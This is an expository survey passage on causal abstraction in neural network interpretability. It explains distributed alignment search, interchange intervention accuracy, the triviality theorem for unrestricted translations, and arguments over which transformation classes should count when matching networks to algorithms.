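Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such grouping breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values within a group. This grouping ignores the second layer, merges h₁ with h₂, and treats the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same because both mean "unequal". The circuit therefore contains less information than the network, since you can't tell from B₁ = 0 which of the two inputs was larger.

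### Recoding variables before grouping them

Trained networks usually spread several intermediate results over the same units, so no grouping of units can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation before the units are grouped. A translation is an invertible map from the values of a model's variables to the values of new variables. It determines the mechanisms of the new variables and which operations on the old model amount to setting a new variable.

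After k steps, program B's running total exceeds program A's by k(n − k). For n = 5, adding 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0 to A's totals of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 gives B's totals of 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15. Subtracting the same amounts recovers A's totals, so this is a translation. It also matches interventions. Setting B's second total to 10 corresponds to setting A's second total to 4, and both programs then return 16. The earlier intervention gave different results only because it set both totals to the same number. Anyone who allows shifts of this kind has to count A and B as the same algorithm.

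Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a system L implements an algorithm H, relative to a class C of translations, if some translation in C turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. They call this abstraction-under-translation. If C contains only the identity map, the algorithm's variables must match separate groups of units. A larger class lets a network implement more algorithms. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm for its task if C is unrestricted.

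### A second circuit for the same task

Geiger, Harding and Icard test their definition on another circuit, with inner variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ compares the first pair, as B₁ does, but nothing in the circuit uses the result. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D₂.

This circuit never compares the second pair separately. Yet it can be translated into the first circuit by keeping d₁ as b₁ and setting b₂ = XNOR(d₁, d₂):

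| Input | d₁ | d₂ | XNOR(d₁, d₂) | B₂ in the first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree for all sixteen inputs. The final answer is XNOR(b₁, b₂), and taking its XNOR with b₁ gives back b₂. The same rule recovers d₂ from b₁ and b₂, so the map is invertible.

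Interventions carry over too, but they look more complicated in the second circuit. Setting B₁ to 1 in the first circuit corresponds to setting D₁ to 1 in the second and replacing D₂'s mechanism with XNOR(A₃, A₄). Setting B₁ to 0 corresponds to setting D₁ to 0 and replacing D₂'s mechanism with XOR(A₃, A₄), which returns 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit implements the first if C includes this translation. Anyone who can carry out the corresponding operations can control the second circuit exactly as the first circuit predicts, and they see no reason to demand more when explaining one fixed pattern of behavior. They recognize that many people will still feel the second circuit does not really run the first algorithm, and they trace this feeling to what people want from explanations. Suppose a child uses the first algorithm to solve the task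 for shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. We would expect the child to manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, because only the second comparison involves anything new, but we have no reason to expect this of the second circuit.

There is also a more direct reason to count the circuits as different algorithms. Nothing uses D₁, so one can delete it like dead code. That leaves only D₂, which could be a table listing the answers for the sixteen inputs. If both the translation and the deletion preserve the algorithm, then by transitivity the circuit that compares each pair is the same algorithm as the table. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to deny that one of the two changes preserves the algorithm. The translation seems more doubtful, since it finds a comparison of the second pair only by combining an unused gate with the finished answer.

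### Searching for a translation

Nobody knows in advance which translation will reveal an algorithm's variables in a trained network. In the early 2020s researchers tried groupings of units one by one, which is slow and fails if the variables are spread over shared units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a translation from data but considers only rotations of a layer's activations.

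They illustrate the idea with a network that computes AND, meaning that it should return "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs (x₁, x₂) turned through 20 degrees:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88.

The natural algorithm has one variable for each input and combines the variables. To test whether h₁ acts as the first variable, we can run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with 0.60, its value from a run on (1, 1). The equivalent replacement in the algorithm changes the first variable from 0 to 1, so the answer should become "true". But the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and it still returns "false".

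Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives new variables equal to x₁ and x₂. If we replace the first variable with its value from the input (1, 1) and rotate forward again, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network returns "true", as the algorithm predicts. The first test failed only because it used single units.

In a larger network DAS has to find the angle, or rather a rotation in many dimensions. The researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many of the rotated coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For each base and source, DAS then

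1. rotates the layer's activations for both inputs;
2. replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source;
3. rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run;
4. compares the output with the algorithm's output under the matching intervention, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error.

Researchers measure success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing inside the network, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network.

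Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on the task of comparing two pairs, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. The network solved the task perfectly, including for objects it had not met in training. They then tested three algorithms. One compares both pairs before combining the results. Another has a variable only for the comparison of the first pair, and the third has a variable only for the identity of the first object. All three give correct answers, and a score of about 0.50 is what guessing would produce. These are the best scores that DAS reached:

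| Inner variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

For both comparisons in the first layer, a search through groups of single units reached only 0.60, and the grouping of units closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. So a rotation was enough to reveal the circuit with B₁ and B₂ in a network that had learned the task from examples.

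These scores are the best of three runs and come from the same data that DAS learned from, so they may be somewhat too high. A test on untrained networks better shows what the search can do by itself. With random weights and small layers, DAS could not raise the score above chance. It could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a wide random layer offers many more directions to search.

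*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied DAS to the language model Alpaca and extended the search to learn how many coordinates a variable needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to study how a Llama model adds.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A second experiment in the same 2023 paper shows that a score of 1.00 can mislead about where a network computes a result. The team studied BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match for an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. The team then searched inside the coordinates assigned to that variable and were able to swap the identity of one word alone, with a score of 0.98. The coordinates therefore held the two words rather than the relation between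 them. In the network that compares pairs, the same check scored 0.51, so the layer tested there did seem to hold the result of the comparison.

The definition permits this kind of mistake even without any translation. Suppose a network copies its four inputs into a hidden layer, then looks up the answer in a table. A researcher could assign the first two copies to B₁, with the value 1 when they are equal, and the other two to B₂ in the same way. Replacing the values in either pair then affects the answer exactly as the circuit predicts, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of this network. But the comparison of each pair happens in the researcher's rule for reading B₁ and B₂ off the copies.

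IIA can't detect the difference because, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, it uses only the algorithm's output and ignores the variables and mechanisms that produce it. IIA is also an average, so a score of 0.90 might mean that a network follows the algorithm almost perfectly on most inputs and does something else on the rest, which is more useful to know than the average. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the inputs into those where an interpretation predicts interventions well and those where it does not.

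Idle parts like D₁ can also occur in real language models. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a language model correctly continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The model also has a unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but the unit has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. A translation can define a new variable that mixes this idle unit with the direction in the activations that controls singular and plural verbs. Swapping the new variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes the verb from "is" to "are". This makes the model appear to choose the verb by the subject's gender, although it never does.

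Sutter, Yao and colleagues found something similar when they looked for a "carry the 1" variable in Llama3.1-8B. The model answers 91 to 27 + 64, which requires a carry. Replacing the carry variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably. The researchers then allowed a slightly larger class of translations, which also apply an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and the interventions worked well. But the model could evidently add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. Removing those two dimensions from the activations lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

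This doesn't completely prove that the model doesn't use those dimensions, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But it does show that being able to steer an answer through a variable is weak evidence that the network normally computes the answer that way. The two circuits differ in the same respect, because D₁ has an effect only when an intervention also changes D₂. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such spurious variables can arise for invertible linear maps and, under stricter conditions, for rotations, so restricting DAS to rotations does not fully remove the problem.

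### From implementation to sameness

Implementation relates a network to an algorithm. To say that two networks run the same algorithm, we also need a relation between the networks. Translation and abstraction provide different relations of this kind.

If C is a group of translations, then "some translation in C turns the first network into the second" is an equivalence relation. When C contains only reorderings and positive rescalings of ReLU units, two networks are equivalent exactly when those changes can turn one into the other. Any translation that doesn't change the inputs or outputs also preserves the function the network computes. Separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, so this standard still counts nearly all of them as different algorithms.

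Abstraction need not hold in both directions. The XNOR circuit is an abstraction of the ReLU network, but the network is not an abstraction of the circuit, because the circuit has no values that distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviews the definitions in use and finds none that requires a one-to-one match between the two models' variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies several definitions and reports that researchers have not agreed on which one suits which situation. Under the usual definitions, abstraction is reflexive, since every model is an abstraction of itself, and transitive, since exact transformations can be carried out one after another. It is therefore a preorder, like Seiller's relation between programs and the two versions of Euclid's method.

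A network therefore implements many algorithms at once. The network that compares pairs also implements the algorithm that has a variable only for the first comparison, since one can ignore B₂ and compute C from B₁, A₃ and A₄. This is why DAS gave high scores to both algorithms. Ignoring B₁ as well leaves an algorithm with only the inputs and the answer.

The natural way to relate two networks is through an algorithm that both implement. This works well if everyone agrees on one algorithm H, because a network either implements H or doesn't. So if P and Q both implement H, and Q and R both implement H, then P and R both implement H.

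Problems start if it's enough for two networks to share *some* algorithm. Every pair of networks that compute the same function shares the one-step algorithm that goes straight from inputs to answer, so the relation becomes as loose as functional equivalence. One could require the shared algorithm to have at least one inner variable, but then the relation is no longer transitive. Consider three circuits for comparing pairs, and allow no translations:

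- P compares the first pair separately, and then computes the answer from that result and the second pair of inputs.
- Q is the circuit with both B₁ and B₂.
- R compares the second pair separately, and then computes the answer from that result and the first pair of inputs.

P and Q both implement an algorithm that has a variable for the first comparison, and Q and R both implement one that has a variable for the second. But P and R share no inner variable, because P has no separate result for the second pair and R has none for the first.

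Researchers can restore transitivity by drawing up a list of algorithms and counting two networks as the same if they implement exactly the same algorithms on the list. This is an equivalence relation for any list. If the list includes the algorithms of P, Q and R, the three circuits all fall into different classes. The choice of list determines the level of detail, much as the choice of allowed changes does for programs.

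In practice, trained networks implement an algorithm only approximately. Strictly speaking, a network that follows the XNOR circuit on every input but one implements a different, more complicated algorithm with the exception built in. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that the simpler circuit may still be the better explanation, for instance if it makes predictions easier. Researchers who accept a score such as 0.90 as good enough can still sort networks by whether they reach it for a given algorithm.

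But two networks that reach that score may match each other less closely than they match the algorithm. If each departs from the algorithm on a different 10% of the interventions, the two networks can differ from each other on 20%. Errors can also build up along a chain of abstractions. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proves, for a suitable measure of error, that if one step has error e and the next has error e′, their combined error is at most e + e′. With a limit of 0.10, two steps with errors of 0.08 each pass separately, but the combined step may have an error of 0.16 and fail. Approximate abstraction with a fixed limit is therefore not guaranteed to be transitive.

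## Why unrestricted transformations make every network run every algorithm

The definition of implementation by matching interventions does not specify which translations may recode a network's activations. If any invertible translation is allowed, a network that solves a task counts as running practically every algorithm for that task. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

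### Rocks, walls and matching parts

In 1988 Hilary Putnam published a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a rule for moving between them. The philosopher Oron Shagrir discusses this proof alongside John Searle's claim that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor.

For example, a rock might warm in the sun from 12 to 16 degrees, one degree a minute. If we label the five temperatures "1", "3", "6", "10" and "15", the rock goes through the running totals of program A, which adds the numbers from 1 to 5 in ascending order. If we label them "5", "9", "12", "14" and "15" instead, it goes through the running totals of program B, which adds the same numbers in descending order. If a program returns to an earlier state, several temperatures can share a label.

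These labels cover a single sequence of events and don't specify what the rock would have done for n = 6, or if someone had changed the second total to 10. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects Putnam's argument but agrees that it shows the need for a better account of implementation. In his account, the state of a computation is a list of values instead of a single label. A physical system implements the computation only if it has a separate part for each value and the causal relations among those parts match the computation's rules. To implement the circuit that compares two pairs, a rock would need one part for B₁, the comparison of the first pair, and another for B₂, the comparison of the second. Changing the second part alone would have to change the answer. Chalmers concludes that implementing a given automaton "places a very strong constraint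 on the system".

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker claim than Putnam's: for a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on a particular run. But a trace doesn't identify an algorithm, because a program that writes down 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 without adding anything has the same trace as program A for n = 5.

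Causal abstraction does not rule out trivial implementations if translations are unrestricted, as Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. This is true even though it seems to meet Chalmers's demands, since each variable of the algorithm gets its own part of the network, and the network has to respond correctly to interventions that never occur in an ordinary run.

### The theorem and its five conditions

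The theorem concerns any network and any algorithm that satisfy five conditions:

- **Countable inputs.** One can arrange the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, and of digital images of a given size.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable answers.** For every layer and every possible answer, some activations of that layer make the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
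- **Enough room.** The network has a unit for each variable of the algorithm, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare unit per layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task on every input.

Under these conditions, some translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. The translation recodes each layer separately and leaves the inputs and the final answer unchanged. The theorem covers interventions that insert values from other runs, including runs that already contain such interventions. It doesn't cover interventions that insert arbitrary values, but the usual experiments don't use those.

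A small example shows how the proof works. In this example, a network compares two pairs of 0s and 1s, and a layer with three units has different activations for each of the sixteen possible inputs. We read each input as a binary number, so that (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8 and (1, 1, 1, 0) is 14. The translation turns the layer's activations into three new variables, which on an ordinary run all equal the input's number. The activations for (1, 0, 0, 0) become (8, 8, 8), and those for (1, 1, 1, 0) become (14, 14, 14). Each variable therefore identifies the whole input. The first stands for B₁, which we read off by looking up the input with that number and checking whether its first pair is equal. The second stands for B₂ in the same way, and the third is a spare.

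Now we run the network on input 8 but replace the second variable with its value from input 14. The new variables hold (8, 14, 8), a combination that no ordinary run produces. To finish the run, we have to turn this combination back into activations, and we are free to choose which ones. We first work out the circuit's output, which is "match" because input 8 has an unequal first pair and input 14 has an unequal second pair. We then assign (8, 14, 8) to unused activations that make the network output "match" too.

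The same network can also implement the other circuit for this task, in which D₁ compares the first pair but has no effect and D₂ computes the final answer directly. Only the choices for the mixed combinations have to change:

| New variables | Answer with B₁ and B₂ | Answer with D₁ and D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 8) | No match | No match |
| (14, 14, 14) | No match | No match |
| (8, 14, 8) | Match | No match |
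| (14, 8, 14) | Match | No match |

The network determines the first two rows. Whoever builds the translation fills in the other two, along with the rest of the 4,080 mixed combinations. The translation therefore contains everything that distinguishes one circuit from the other.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. If one can list the inputs, one can also list all the activations that they and the permitted interventions produce. No list can contain all the real numbers, so the translation can always give each of these activations its own code in every new variable. There are also always enough activations for the mixed combinations. When a layer's activations clearly lead to an answer, all sufficiently similar activations lead to the same answer, and there are too many of these to list. The translation can therefore use different activations for each combination,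 which keeps it invertible. The spare variable carries the results of earlier steps forward to later layers.

### How much the conditions exclude

The condition about lost information is fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, meets it with probability 1 when its weights are random and it computes with exact real numbers. They also ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated the test ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The condition about reachable answers can fail in language models, because some words in a large vocabulary may never get the highest score, whatever the input. Other researchers have found that this rarely happens in practice.

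Some networks fall outside the theorem. The small hand-written ReLU network for comparing pairs computes only differences in its first layer, so the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give activations of 0 and 0, and every later layer also has the same activations for both pairs. No translation can make this network implement an algorithm with an inner variable for the first object's identity, because the first layer discards that information.

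Putnam argued that any object implements any automaton, whereas the theorem applies only to networks that give the right answers. A network that multiplies doesn't implement an algorithm for addition. But researchers want to tell apart algorithms for the same task, and the only distinction the theorem leaves between those is whether they fit into the network.

Chalmers's demands don't prevent this result, because each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own new variable and all the interventions have the predicted effects. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and think it plausibly applies to all the earlier causal accounts.

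A defender of Chalmers could object that the new variables aren't parts of the network in any ordinary sense, because each depends on all the units in its layer. It is as if someone divided a rock into three "parts" that were each the whole rock. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to every translation that mixes units, including the rotation that revealed the circuit with B₁ and B₂ in a trained network. Banning all mixing would therefore exclude the best evidence that the network implements this circuit.

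### Learning the translations

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it might be impossible to find in practice. The translation would also need unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, far too few to give every text its own code.

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn translations from data, using the distributed alignment search (DAS) procedure with three classes of maps. The first leaves the units as they are, and the procedure searches for the best groups of them. The second consists of rotations and reflections of a layer's activations. The third consists of reversible networks, neural networks whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

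Their first task was again to compare two pairs of objects, each object represented by four random numbers. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units, which solved the task almost perfectly. They then fitted the maps to 1,280,000 interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones. As in the original DAS study, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the comparisons of the pairs are available early in the network and hard to find later. When the maps were reversible networks, the algorithm that compares both pairs and the one that compares only the first pair scored close to 1.00 in all three layers. Any conclusion about where the network holds the comparison therefore depends on the class of maps.

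An algorithm with an inner variable for the first object's identity scored about 0.50 with all three classes, no better than guessing, although by the theorem a suitable translation exists in this case too. A reversible network fitted to only 1,000 interventions scored more than 0.99 on them, but one fitted to the full 1,280,000 never got above 0.55, even on the data used to fit it. The reversible network was probably too small to store such a complicated map. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest ones for inputs that disagreed. For the inputs themselves, the ratio was only about two. Training had pushed together the activations for inputs that the network could treat alike, which made individual objects hard to recover.

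Geiger and colleagues found translations for two of the three algorithms without much trouble. Their statement that the translations were strikingly difficult to find, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them, is true only of the algorithm with the first object's identity.

A related experiment gives the clearest evidence of what is lost, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The inputs are three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair is equal and at least one of the other pairs is equal as well. Write p, q and r for the statements that the first, middle and last pairs are equal. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", and returns "true" if either holds. The other computes q and "p or r", and returns "true" if both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained one network for each algorithm so that interventions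 on set groups of its units had the effects the algorithm predicts. They then tested both networks for both algorithms, with these approximate scores in the second layer:

| Network trained to use | Own algorithm, rotations | Other algorithm, rotations | Either algorithm, reversible networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | 1.00 | 0.75 | Close to 1.00 |
| q, "p or r" | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

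Rotations picked out the algorithm that each network had learned, while reversible networks could hardly tell the two apart.

### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested the network for comparing pairs before any training, when its weights were still random. With the most complicated reversible network as the map, the algorithm that compares both pairs scored above 0.80 in the first layer. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

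They found the same thing in language models. The task, known as indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then returns the other person's name. They looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

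Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with random weights, models of all four sizes scored 100% on matching the algorithm. The two smaller models also matched it after training, though less well. The researchers suspect that long training had squeezed these models' activations into a few directions, which makes information harder to extract.

The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The comparison gave similar results for most of five versions of the model trained from different random starting points. One version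 never learned the task, and for another the search found no good map.

A model that can't do a task can still match an algorithm that can, as the small case with numbered inputs shows. Without an intervention, the translation recodes the activations and then restores them, so a failing model still fails. But an intervention that combines two different inputs nearly always produces a mixed combination such as (8, 14, 8). A flexible translation can map that combination to activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, whatever the model would do by itself. IIA, the score in these experiments, counts only runs with interventions, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network solves the task. Researchers have to check its ordinary answers separately.

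In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. In a further experiment on the largest model, Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets. The search then found no translation that worked for the model with random weights, while the trained model still scored 100% with a reversible network and fairly high with rotations. Apparently the random model's earlier translation had memorized what to do with particular names, much as the translation in the proof stores an answer for each combination.

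Generalization is therefore a useful but insufficient test. In the task with pairs, the untrained network still scored above 0.80 when tested on new lists of random numbers. Even when a translation works on new names, as it did for the trained model, another translation might make a different algorithm work equally well, as in the task with three pairs.

### Choosing the level of description

Sutter and colleagues hold the algorithm fixed and vary the translation, but one can also vary the level of description. Sun and Toneva ask when two networks share an interpretation, and consider a definition that requires only that *some* choice of variables makes the two match. They argue in an appendix (Theorem E.1) that any two models that compute the same function on the task satisfy this definition, so it reduces to functional equivalence. They give three constructions, and program A and program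 C, which computes n(n + 1)/2, illustrate what each one needs.

The first uses the one-step algorithm that any two programs share if they compute the same function. Here that algorithm goes straight from n to the total. The only assumption is that a description without inner variables counts as an interpretation.

The second construction is a larger program that runs A and C side by side and returns the average of their results. For n = 5, both return 15, and so does the average. A and C are supposed to be abstractions of this program because each describes one half of it and ignores the other. This works for ordinary runs, but not for all interventions. If we set A's second total to 10, A returns 22 and C still returns 15, so the larger program returns 18.5. A matches the larger program only if we read A's result before the averaging, or if we exclude interventions on inner variables.

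The program can avoid this problem by adding the two results instead of averaging them, then subtracting the correct total, which it computes separately. After the intervention on A, it returns 22 + 15 − 15 = 22, and an intervention on C alone changes the output in the same way. So one program can implement both A and C, since it contains them both. But this gives no reason to call A and C the same algorithm, because a standard that equates two programs whenever a third implements both is no stricter than functional equivalence.

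The third construction matches the two models directly, without a simpler description or a larger program. It applies if each model has an idle variable that never affects its output. Sun and Toneva use the fact that an invertible map can pack several real numbers into one. For example, alternating the digits of 0.52 and 0.31 gives 0.5321, from which one can recover both. (A complete proof needs extra care with decimals that end in repeating 9s.) The construction packs all of A's working values into C's idle variable and unpacks A's idle variable into C's working values.

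Translating between the two programs takes more than packing. If A's idle variable is always 0, it unpacks into the same values for every n, whereas C's working values are 6 and 30 when n = 5, and 7 and 42 when n = 6. We can correct this with an adjustment that depends on n, which both programs receive as input. Interventions still don't match, because changing one of C's working values changes C's answer, while the corresponding change in A affects only the idle variable. The matching intervention on A must therefore also override the rule for A's output, which amounts to making A return whatever C would return.

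Removing idle variables before the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. Most people would say that adding an idle variable to a program doesn't change its algorithm. If so, A is the same algorithm as A plus an idle variable, and C is the same algorithm as C plus an idle variable. The third construction equates the two programs with idle variables, so by transitivity A and C are the same algorithm.

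Sun and Toneva conclude that any useful comparison of interpretations must first fix the variables and also limit how one may match them to a network. That limit is necessary even with an agreed list of algorithms. Suppose two networks count as the same when they implement exactly the same algorithms on the list. If translations are unrestricted, and the networks are large enough and meet the theorem's other conditions, every network that solves the task implements the whole list, so they all count as the same. Similarly, allowing every function-preserving permutation in Yanofsky's scheme for programs left only functional equivalence.

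### What a match can still show

The theorem and the experiments show that matching interventions are not enough to identify an algorithm when the network can be recoded in any way. A high score from a flexible translation is therefore weak evidence on its own that the network runs the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues still keep the broad definition of implementation, and read the proof as a method for controlling the network. The proof does provide such a method, but to build the translation for (8, 14, 8), we had to work out the circuit's answer ourselves. When the network returns that answer, we learn about our translation and nothing about how the network compares pairs on its own. Geiger and colleagues accept that an implementation in this sense may explain very little.

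Tests that allow only a limited class of translations are still informative, because a network can fail them. With rotations, the networks for three pairs matched their own algorithms far better than the alternatives, and the largest Pythia model matched well only after it had learned its task. Yet these results don't show that rotations are the right class. Sutter and colleagues say that the Pythia results incline them toward linear maps, but that they can't formally justify this choice. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they can supply part of the solution themselves.

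## Which transformations should be allowed

If every invertible translation is allowed, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task counts as running every algorithm for it. If none is allowed, a network can only run algorithms whose variables occupy separate groups of units, and trained networks rarely separate their variables this way. Researchers have proposed several classes of translations between these extremes. Researchers who allow too few translations will miss algorithms that a network uses, and those who allow too many may credit the network with computation that the translation performs.

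### Single units and rotations

The smallest class of transformations leaves a layer's activations as they are, so researchers can only choose how to group the units. One reason to allow nothing more is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Sutter and colleagues call the idea that networks store information in individual units the "privileged bases hypothesis". Most of the evidence they cite for it is indirect, such as units with unusually large activations.

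This class fails on the network that learned to compare two pairs of objects, because searching through single units worked far less well there than learning a rotation. There is even less reason to treat single units as special in the queries and keys of attention layers, where a change of basis leaves the network's function unchanged.

The case for rotations rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes information in directions of a layer's activations, or in subspaces spanned by several directions. The psychologist Paul Smolensky proposed a version of it in 1986. It is plausible because each unit in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of activations, so it can read information stored along a direction in one step. Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation lists studies that use linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment,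 factual recall and grammar. Neuroscientists also commonly use linear maps to relate brain recordings to computational models.

Another advantage of linear maps is that they can't do much computing themselves. Suppose two units hold a and b, each either −1 or 1, and a researcher wants a single coordinate that is high when a = b and low otherwise. A linear coordinate with a constant shift has the form va + wb + c. Its values for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to 2c, and so do its values for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the first two values can't both be higher than the last two. Therefore, if a linear coordinate does hold the comparison, the network must have computed it.

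*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) ran this test with a and b spread over 64 dimensions. A linear classifier was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. A classifier that could also multiply coordinates was always right, because ab is 1 exactly when a = b.

This protection applies only when a variable gets a single coordinate. If the researcher assigns both units to the variable, the rule for reading its value can compute the comparison. Something similar happened with BERT, where the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between two words actually held the words themselves.

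Rotations also have their own drawback, because a harmless change to the weights can prevent a rotation from isolating a variable. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and two units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the two activations by (1, 1), and raising x₂ changes them by (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so a rotation can give each input its own coordinate.

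Suppose we now double the first unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights. The network computes the same function in the same way, but the two changes are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular. No rotation can separate the inputs exactly, but an invertible linear map can, by halving the first activation before rotating. Anyone who thinks that rescaling a unit preserves the algorithm therefore has a reason to allow all invertible linear maps.

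### Equal scores and the final layer

Lee and Kondor prove a theorem that supports allowing linear maps in one part of a network. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final hidden vector (the activations in its last layer) by a readout matrix. Each row of the matrix produces the score of one possible output.

Suppose two networks have final hidden vectors γ(x) and γ\*(x) of the same length d, and readout matrices Λ and Λ\*. Their scores are equal for every input x, so Λ\*γ\*(x) = Λγ(x). The theorem also requires that the vectors γ(x) span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d, meaning that each has d linearly independent rows. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix A such that

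γ\*(x) = A⁻ᵀγ(x) and Λ\* = ΛAᵀ.

Here Aᵀ is the transpose of A, which swaps its rows and columns, and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ.

For example, the hidden vector (3, 1) and the readout row (1, 2) give a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If A = diag(2, 1), multiplying the readout row by A gives (2, 2), and multiplying the hidden vector by the inverse of A gives (1.5, 1). The score is still 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 5.

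This example illustrates the formulas but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because one row can't determine two coordinates. The hidden vector (5, 0) would also score 5. Adding a second row, (1, 0), gives a score of 3, so the first coordinate must be 3, and the score of 5 then makes the second coordinate 1. The proof similarly uses d independent rows to calculate a network's hidden vector linearly from its scores. Because the two networks have the same scores, each hidden vector can also be calculated linearly from the other.

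Many readouts also add a bias to each score. Shifting all of one network's hidden vectors by a fixed amount then leaves its scores unchanged if its biases are adjusted to compensate. The two networks' hidden vectors are then related by an affine map, which is a linear map followed by a constant shift. Lee and Kondor also show that if the scores agree only approximately, the hidden vectors are approximately related by a linear map. This guarantee is weaker if moving the hidden vectors in some direction barely changes the scores.

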